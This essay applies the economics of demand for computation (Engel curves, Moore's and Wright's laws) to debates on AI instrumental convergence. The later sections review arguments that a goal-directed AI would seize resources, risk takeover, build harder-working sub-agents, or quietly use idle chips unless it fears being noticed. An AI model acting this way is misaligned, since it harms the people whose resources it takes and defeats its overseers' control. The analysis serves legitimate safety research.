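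An Engel curve shows how spending on a product changes with income. For audiovisual equipment, the level at which spending flattened rose as prices fell relative to other goods, even though lower prices should have let more households buy as much as they wanted and made satiation easier to see. Telephones went through a similar change as mobile phones, answering machines and internet services were added to the same spending category.

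Chai and Moneta suspected that firms facing slow demand invent better products to escape it. Their data fit this idea but do not establish it, because relative prices and the distribution of income also changed between 1974 and 2001. For the computing record, the cause matters less than the fact that total demand in a category can keep growing even when demand for each product in it levels off.

In *Learning to consume*, Witt (2001) explains how people can keep buying without end even when their wants can be satisfied. People satisfy some wants directly, by eating or drinking, and soon have enough. They satisfy others with what Witt calls tools, such as clothes, beds and televisions. Being warm enough, or having had enough entertainment for the evening, does not limit the number or quality of tools a person might buy. Computers are tools in this sense, so an owner who has finished the day's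 work may still pay for a faster one.

Witt distinguishes two kinds of learning that keep demand growing. People learn new ways to satisfy the wants they have, and they acquire new wants by association. Someone who often eats with friends at a well-laid table may come to want fine tableware for its own sake. An agent whose goal really is fixed could find new tools for its task, but it could not acquire new wants by association.

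*Tackling Keynes' question* (Chai, 2017), a review of research inspired by Witt, reports that the average American bought about three pairs of shoes a year between 1955 and 1970, and that spending on shoes barely grew although incomes rose. Spending grew faster after the 1970s, when people started to wear athletic shoes to signal status and group membership, in addition to the purposes shoes already served.

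By contrast, Chai reports that people in rich countries stopped increasing the amount of sugar they ate even as incomes rose and sugar got cheaper, apparently because they had enough calories. Producers then offered artificial sweeteners to people worried about their weight. Spending on sweet food could keep growing because these satisfied the wish to be healthy as well as the wish for something sweet.

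### Bessen's model of cloth, steel and cars

In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen studied a similar levelling off in whole industries, using two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars. Employment in these industries first grew as machines raised output per worker, then later fell as productivity continued to rise.

If a worker produces 1 percent more and the price falls by 1 percent, an industry needs more workers only if the quantity it sells rises by more than 1 percent. This is the threshold for the Jevons effect, with labour in place of coal. Growing employment is therefore a sign of elastic demand and falling employment a sign of inelastic demand, though imports can also reduce jobs.

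In Bessen's model, each possible purchase has a maximum price that someone would pay. A first set of clothes is worth a lot to its buyer, and a tenth set much less. When cloth is expensive, people make only the most valuable purchases, so a price cut adds many sales relative to the few already made. When cloth is cheap, people already make most of the purchases they care about, so another price cut adds few.

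The table shows this for a hypothetical good. Half of the possible purchases are worth more than $100 to the potential buyer. The values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where one standard deviation is a factor of three.

| Price | Share of possible purchases made | Price elasticity | Spending, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | 2% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| $300 | 16% | 1.4 | 2.3 |
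| $100 | 50% | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| $33 | 84% | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| $11 | 98% | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Spending peaks when people make about a third of the possible purchases. Tastes don't change in this example, and the elasticity falls only because people run out of new purchases to make. British demand for light followed roughly this course, although new activities and rising incomes kept adding purchases.

### One good or many

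Individual computing applications probably follow Bessen's curve. Once a firm has computerised its payroll, cheaper computers give it little reason to run the payroll more often. Payroll software may use more operations each year, but the number of payslips depends on the number of employees.

Computation as a whole is harder to fit into the model because the products that use it keep changing. In this way it resembles the category of postage and telephones, whose contents changed under the same name.

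If no existing application needs more operations when computation gets cheaper, then after a tenfold fall in price the old applications cost a tenth as much to run. For total spending to stay the same, nine-tenths of all operations must then come from applications that were not worth running before. Between the 1940s and the early 2000s, the price of computation fell nearly 200-billionfold, which is about 11 tenfold falls, and new applications would have had to make up nine-tenths of all operations after each one.

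This overstates the need for new applications, since existing ones can also gain users and use more computation, as weather models did when they adopted finer grids. But it suggests how much sustained spending can depend on people wanting new things from computers.

The Technium's *No Limit for Better* argues that AI could be an exception to satiation. The essay accepts that people reach a limit with food, clothing, entertainment and even bandwidth. Its example is Netflix and Spotify, which can offer unlimited use for a fixed fee because subscribers soon have enough. This is good evidence that demand for a single use can saturate even when additional use is free.

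The essay argues that AI differs because its main users will be other AI systems. A person could assign thousands of agents to a project, have them repeatedly check the result, and ask for something better the next day, because "there appears to be no limit for better."

There is usually a limit to how much computation a fixed task can use. If each check catches half of the remaining errors, ten checks leave about one in a thousand of the original errors, and the next ten can hardly improve the result. The owner can always ask for a better film or a more ambitious building, but that raises the standard and gives the agents a different task. The essay is right that AI can free computation from the limit of human working hours, but endless demand would still require someone who keeps asking for more, or a goal that can never be fully met.

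### Why computing has such a long record

People picked computing as their example because its price has fallen so far for so long. Elastic demand may have helped cause that fall.

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, thought the industry's progress depended on an elastic market, one in which people buy much more as prices fall. He is best known for Moore's law, his observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. On the law's fortieth anniversary in 2005, Roy and Shukla asked him whether the industry should use progress to make existing products cheaper. Moore replied that if it sold the same number of laptops at $100 instead of $1,000, it would not earn enough to keep improving them. Without an elastic market, he said, the industry's economics would "collapse very rapidly."

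*Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006) describes three forecasts that executives made at a conference in 1964. One predicted that the industry would make 750 million logic gates (basic circuits) a year. Another expected each silicon wafer to hold 250,000 gates, and a third expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Together, these forecasts implied that the whole industry would need 3,000 wafers a year, at a total manufacturing cost of $30,000.

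The forecasts for density and cost were roughly right, after allowing for inflation and larger wafers, but the forecast for demand was far too low. If demand had been as low as forecast, the industry could hardly have afforded the research that improved density and cost. By 1997, chipmakers were spending $20 to $30 billion a year on research and development, according to the Scientific American article *Gordon E. Moore*.

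In *Keynote Transcript*, Moore (2003) called the market "fantastically elastic". Over 35 years, the industry's transistor shipments had grown 300-million-fold and its revenue 80-fold. If lower prices caused all of that growth, the elasticity was about 1.3. If economic growth and inflation would have raised revenue 15-fold anyway, the elasticity was only about 1.1, though even that can keep revenue rising for decades as prices fall.

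Higher sales can also reduce costs directly, because manufacturers learn from experience. According to a rule known as Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If lower costs lead to lower prices, and lower prices raise sales, the two effects reinforce each other. When production grows at a steady rate, the growth rate is:

g = a/(1 − wε)

Here a is the rate at which demand would grow at a constant price, w is the strength of learning, and ε is the price elasticity of demand. The price falls at the rate wg, and the formula holds only when wε is below one.

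Suppose demand would grow by 3 percent a year at constant prices and w is 0.5, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 29 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, production grows by 4 percent a year and the price falls by 2 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, production grows by 12 percent a year and the price falls by 6 percent. Over 50 years, the price falls by a factor of 2.7 in the first case and 20 in the second. Someone who studied only goods whose prices had fallen at least tenfold would see only the second case, and might conclude that demand is always elastic.

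Evidence from real industries is harder to interpret because higher output can lower costs and lower costs can also raise output. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) partly avoids this problem by studying American military production in the Second World War, when the government ordered the weapons it needed regardless of cost. Growing experience and other technical progress contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Elastic demand could therefore speed up a fall in price, but much of the fall would probably happen anyway.

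Prices can also keep falling when demand looks inelastic. Figures in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) imply that the cost of producing milk fell by almost four-fifths over 78 years while output less than doubled. Milk is an extreme case because its cost fell unusually fast relative to the growth in output. The price of light in Britain, a more familiar example, fell another hundredfold after 1900, when the elasticity was mostly below one.

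Strong demand does not guarantee lower prices either. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the inflation-adjusted price of coal shows no long-term trend over 150 years, although people burned far more of it. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States doubled or tripled, while the price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. The technology itself must explain much of the difference. Chipmakers could keep shrinking transistors, which has no equivalent in coal mining.

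Selection therefore probably explains part of the computing record. It helps explain why people cite computing rather than milk, but not why computing had so many uses. Chipmakers' price cuts and research funding would have achieved little if cheap computation had been useless for accounting, design or communication. The executive who underestimated demand in 1964 worked in the industry, yet he did not foresee how many uses people would find for chips.

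The industry created some of its own demand through software that was too demanding for older machines, as Moore acknowledged to Roy and Shukla. But wasteful software cannot explain why people bought their first computer or why weather services wanted faster ones.

Selection is a bigger problem for the inference from computing to other buyers. If demand had become inelastic in the 1960s, chips would probably have improved more slowly, and fewer people would now cite them as evidence about demand in general. Chai and Moneta's 18 spending categories are a fairer sample because they were not chosen for falling prices or fast growth. The level at which spending flattened rose in ten of them but not in the other eight.

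## Whether the pattern carries over to a machine with a goal

The best-known argument that a capable machine would want a lot of computation hardly draws on the history of computing. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) asks what a superintelligence, an AI far better than any person at planning and reasoning, would do with matter, energy and computing power. He assumes it has a final goal, something it pursues for its own sake, which could be as odd as making paperclips or calculating the digits of pi.

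### Bostrom's reasons

People usually acquire far more than they need to live. Bostrom attributes some of the excess to comfort and convenience, and much of it to social concerns such as status, friends, mates and influence. He calls it "entirely unwarranted" to infer that a machine without competitors, which would have no use for status, would settle for a modest amount of computation, perhaps enough to run its own mind and a virtual world.

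He argues that the value of resources depends on what the available technology can do with them. Advanced technology could make almost any matter or energy useful for almost any purpose. With more computing hardware, the machine could think faster, keep thinking for longer or run simulated civilisations, and it could use other materials for backups and defences. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet's resources.

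Resources would also become easier to acquire. Bostrom's example is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds. By building and launching one successful probe, the machine could gradually colonise much of the observable universe, so even resources of slight value might be worth collecting. Discounting the future would not change this, because a machine that gives little weight to resources it will gain in 100 million years also gives little weight to the resources it will use to launch a probe then.

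Even a machine that cared only about its home planet would have reasons to collect resources elsewhere. It could use them to strengthen the planet's defences and to build computers that work out better ways of using the planet.

In a footnote, Bostrom extends the argument to an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then check again. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking, and keeps acquiring resources for more checks, as long as no other action would serve its goal better. Bostrom adds the condition that acquiring the resources has no relevant downside for the agent.

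None of these reasons depends on how people behave, so the argument would be just as strong if everyone had lost interest in faster computers in 1970. The history of computing supports at most one premise of the argument, that resources gain uses as technology improves.

Bostrom also limits the conclusion. For an agent without advanced technology, acquiring more may not be worth the investment, and an agent's rivals may have already claimed everything within reach. Not every agent needs a better mind, either. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and then digests part of its own brain.

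### One goal that is never satisfied

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider whether an AI could have enough. A diver who runs out of oxygen will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone on land stockpiles oxygen canisters. The desire for wealth, or for a better world, is much harder to satisfy than the desire for oxygen. A person with both kinds of desire always has some reason to want more.

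Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of an AI with many complicated goals. Even if most of those goals could be fully satisfied, a single goal that couldn't be would give the AI a use for all the remaining resources in the universe. A goal the AI could never be certain it had achieved would have the same effect. An AI that wanted only to paint one car red could spend extra energy on making sure the car was red and on stopping anyone from painting it blue. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another part of the supplement, they predict that it would want much more powerful computers, because better thinking would help with all its other problems.

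How strong the insatiable goal has to be depends on what resources cost the agent. Suppose that the agent has satisfied its other goals, and that R units of resources bring it a benefit of w·f(R) towards the last one. Here w is the strength of the goal, and f rises more and more slowly as R grows. If each unit costs c, measured in other things the agent cares about, it should stop acquiring when:

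w·f′(R) = c

The term f′(R) is the amount one more unit adds to f. How much the agent takes depends on c and w only through their ratio, so an agent with a goal a million times weaker takes just as much if c is also a million times smaller. When c is zero, any goal with a strength above zero is enough, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

If each unit has a real cost, an agent with a weak goal may take very few. If f is the logarithm of R, the agent takes w/c units, where w is the strength of its goal and c is the cost per unit. At a cost of one millionth per unit, it takes a million units if its goal has strength one, and one unit if its goal has strength one millionth.

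An agent that tries to seize resources can also risk what it already has. Suppose its satisfied goals are worth 1 to it, unlimited resources would add 0.001, and it would lose everything if it tried to seize them and failed. It should try only if the chance of failure is below about one in a thousand. Only a very capable agent could have odds that good.

An agent with many goals is more likely to have an insatiable one, but it is also more likely to have one that conflicts with taking things. Thorstad (2026) uses himself as an example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Thorstad therefore separates three claims: that power is useful to many agents, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue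 it to the point of catastrophe. In the formula, scruples like his raise c. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that nobody knows how to give an AI such scruples reliably.

The comparison with people does little to support the argument. A set of goals is insatiable if any one of them is, and this logic would hold even if everything people wanted could be easily satisfied. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe such comparisons as simplifications of a deeper reason. They think a mind that keeps pushing the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes a little and then stops.

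People could serve as evidence about whether a mind with many goals will have an insatiable one. Humans have many goals, and many people never stop wanting more money. But humans are only one species, and some of their desire for wealth comes from comparing themselves with others, as both Keynes and Bostrom recognised. An AI without rivals might not have that desire.

### Drives that come from evolution

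The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that intelligence brings a drive to acquire things. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he points out that evolution kept the organisms that survived and reproduced, so every animal's abilities exist because they served those ends. AI developers keep whichever model settings do well on training tasks, and they do not normally reward a model for staying in existence or for holding resources of its own. Drexler compares this with breeding dogs or cattle to be useful. He expects that, by default, AI systems will apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task.

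This is a good objection to reasoning directly from computer buyers to machines, since every buyer so far has been an evolved creature or an organisation run by such creatures. It is weaker against Bostrom, who had already set human drives aside. Drexler accepts instrumental convergence given its conditions, but stresses that it holds only for systems that act on final goals, and that many people drop this condition and apply it to anything intelligent. A system that drafts a plan on request and then stops has no remaining goal that more computation would serve.

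In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues that commercial pressure will push developers towards agents that do not stop. He imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. Its developer, he says, would call that a failure and build another AI. Developers also train models on harder and harder problems, which rewards persistence.

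Drexler and Yudkowsky agree that developers select for usefulness but disagree about what usefulness requires. Persistence does not prove that an agent has a lasting goal, because an agent can work on a task for every hour its owner allows and stop pursuing the goal when the task ends. But the distinction matters less as tasks get longer. An agent running a company for ten years would be acting on a goal for ten years, whatever happened afterwards.

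Drexler also describes how human wants can reach machines directly. Language models learn from text by and about people who want to survive, get rich and gain power, and can reproduce these patterns in contexts that prompt them. He considers such patterns easier to change than drives that organise a whole mind.

If a model does imitate human acquisitiveness, the history of computing becomes relevant again as evidence of the behaviour it would copy, rather than of whether more computation serves its goal. The model should also copy the limits of human demand. If it behaved like an ordinary computer buyer, it would want a faster laptop every few years, which is far less computation than a colonised universe would provide in Bostrom's scenario. A model that imitated an ambitious tycoon would be more worrying.

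### Randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would have final goals, and asks what it would do if those goals were random. He gives each possible history of the world a score for how much the agent likes it. The scores are independent of one another and have the same average, so the setup favours no particular kind of desire. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected score.

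In a one-off choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is acquiring a great deal of computing power. When there are more options or several stages, Gallow finds that the agent tends to choose actions that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged, and lead to more choices later.

An example based on one of Gallow's illustrates the bias towards later choices. Suppose the agent knows that it will see ten prizes, one a day, and that taking one ends the game. With random desires, its favourite is equally likely to be any of the ten, so it has a 90 percent chance of turning down the first.

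Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, developing technology or improving the agent's own mind. Improving its mind may even leave more to chance, because the agent cannot know in advance what it will choose afterwards.

Gallow also objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because they would rather spend the time on something else. The usual reply is that a superintelligence could get resources while giving up very little. But what counts as a sacrifice for an agent depends on what it wants, so this reply assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. If all it wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk.

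A reader of the earlier draft *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that none of the actions in Gallow's models resembles acquiring resources or technology. The equal odds apply to two complete plans, but instrumental convergence is about the first steps of good plans.

Suppose an agent starts at zero on a number line and has ten days to reach a target, which is equally likely to be any whole number from −90 to 90. It can walk one place a day, or spend the first day building a vehicle that covers up to ten places a day. Any two complete plans that end at different numbers are equally likely to reach the target. But the agent can reach only 21 of the 181 numbers on foot, so it needs the vehicle for 88 percent of the possible targets.

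Gallow replied to the reader that two biases would have opposite effects. More plans begin with the step that opens up later choices, but those plans may also be less predictable, and Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger. The reader then suggested a case that removes both biases, in which every action has a known result and better technology makes each action more powerful without increasing the number of available actions.

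The answer in that case depends on how the agent values similar outcomes. If every history has its own independent score, powerful actions are no better than weak ones, because they lead to the same number of histories. If similar outcomes get similar scores, powerful actions give the agent a more varied set to choose from, and the best of them is likely to be better. Most recognisable goals give similar outcomes similar scores. A paperclip maker, for instance, values all histories with a million paperclips about equally. Gallow's result therefore applies best to agents whose desires have no pattern, and developers are unlikely to build many of those.

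Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited form of the thesis. Tarsney describes an agent's power by how probable it can make different outcomes. If a new position preserves everything the agent could already bring about and extends its options a little in every direction, an agent with randomly chosen desires will almost certainly prefer that position and accept at least a small risk to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computation might add to an agent's power in this way, but warns that this picture idealises them quite a bit.

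Free information never leaves a perfectly rational agent worse off, because the agent can always act as it would have without it. The same should be true of free computation, although current models sometimes reason from a right answer to a wrong one. But the agent doesn't always benefit, and Bostrom notes that information has no value if it could not affect any decision.

Real choices also involve trade-offs. A machine that uses a warehouse for computers cannot use it for steel, and nobody can tell which use gives it more power without knowing what it wants. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict little in most situations, but more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

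### Three kinds of agent

An agent's demand for computation depends heavily on whether and how its goal ends. Bostrom's paperclips can illustrate three possibilities: an agent that stops at 32 paperclips, an agent that keeps trying to make sure there are 32, and an agent that tries to get as many as it can.

An agent that stops when its counter reads 32 needs a fixed amount of computation. If operations get cheaper, it does the same job for less money, so its price elasticity of demand is zero. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers use goals like this. If an AI wants something that costs little, they should consider providing it as long as they do not catch the AI behaving dangerously. For example, an AI might want a high score from whatever grades its work, which a developer can grant at almost no cost. The essay concedes that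 the method would not work indefinitely, since AIs could become vastly more powerful than humanity.

A threshold limits the agent's target but not its methods, and a dependable limit would have to cover both. If several plans would produce 32 paperclips, an agent indifferent between them might choose one that takes over a factory. Yudkowsky points out that a very lazy agent might also build a hard-working one to do its job.

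The agent that wants to be sure comes from Bostrom's footnote. Suppose it starts with a 1 percent doubt about whether it has met its paperclip goal, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. It should check again only if the check is worth more than its price. The table gives prices and spending as fractions of the finished job's value to the agent.

| Price of one check | Checks made | Total spending |
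|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 4 | 4 millionths |
| One billionth | 7 | 7 billionths |
| One trillionth | 10 | 10 trillionths |
| Zero | No limit | Zero |

When the price falls a millionfold, the agent makes six more checks and its spending falls 400,000-fold. It keeps checking forever only if the price is zero.

After many checks, the agent's remaining doubt may mostly be about faults in its own sensors or memory, which another count would not reveal. If its doubt shrinks slowly, the agent will buy far more computation, as weather forecasters do, but its spending must still eventually fall because the job has a finite value.

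The third agent has no such limit, but that does not mean it turns everything into computers. If it wants digits of pi, computation is the product, and it has no reason to build anything that does not help it compute. If it wants paperclips, it has to divide its matter between computers and paperclips. Suppose its output is proportional to the matter left for paperclips, multiplied by computation to the power g. The best share of matter for computers is then:

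g/(1 + g)

With g at 0.1, the agent devotes 9 percent of its matter to computing. If computers become a thousand times more efficient, that share does not change, and the agent carries out a thousand times as many operations with the same matter. If better planning eventually stops helping, g falls towards zero and nearly all the matter becomes paperclips. This agent would take all the matter it could reach, even though more efficient computers would never lead it to devote a larger share of that matter to computing.

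### Cheap operations and free matter

When each operation takes less hardware and energy, an agent can do more with the chips and electricity it already has. Whether it would take more matter is a separate question, which depends on the matter's opportunity cost, the value of its best alternative use. A data centre's electricity could heat homes or run a factory, so its opportunity cost is high. If an agent cares nothing about a distant rock and would otherwise leave it alone, the opportunity cost of turning the rock into computers is close to zero, though the agent would still have to reach the rock and process it.

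In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares model such cases mathematically. They divide the universe into regions, and their agent cares about the state of only some of them. According to a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *New paper* (2015), highly capable agents in this model nearly always try to extract resources from regions they do not care about, provided the resources are worth more to them than what they use up in extracting them. The agent leaves regions inhabited by people alone only if it values the state of those regions for its own sake. Tarsney notes that the model depends on particular assumptions about how regions change and produce new resources.

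Market elasticities cannot show how much such an agent would take. If elasticity is constant, whether at 0.1 or 2, the quantity demanded grows without limit as the price approaches zero. On Hull and Sattath's straight-line demand curve, buyers take only four times the original quantity when the good is free. Every estimate for computing comes from buyers who paid a price and had other uses for the money. An agent that gives up nothing to take matter will keep taking it for as long as it has any use for more, which depends on its goal. The agent that stops at 32 has no reason either to take the rock or to leave it alone.

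Matter that an agent can take at no loss to itself may be very valuable to someone else. Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives less than a two-billionth of the Sun's light. A machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose that fraction of the energy it would otherwise collect. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. Yudkowsky uses the comparison to argue that even a very wealthy owner will not give something away without some reason to.

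By the same arithmetic, the machine might need only a weak reason to leave the gap. It would do so if it valued life on Earth at more than a two-billionth of everything else it could do with the Sun's energy. A tiny concern for people could therefore be enough to make it spare them, just as a tiny insatiable goal is enough to make a machine take matter when it gives up nothing by doing so. However, Yudkowsky and Soares think that sparing them would have a bigger downside for the machine than the lost sunlight, because people might build a rival superintelligence.

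Today's AI agents rarely have free computing resources, because they mostly run on chips that other customers would pay to use. When an agent works within a budget and pays the market price, estimates of elasticity are a reasonable guide to its owner's response to a fall in price. But an agent with access to chips that would otherwise sit idle overnight gives up nothing by using them, unless it cares about the owner's electricity bill or the risk that someone will notice.
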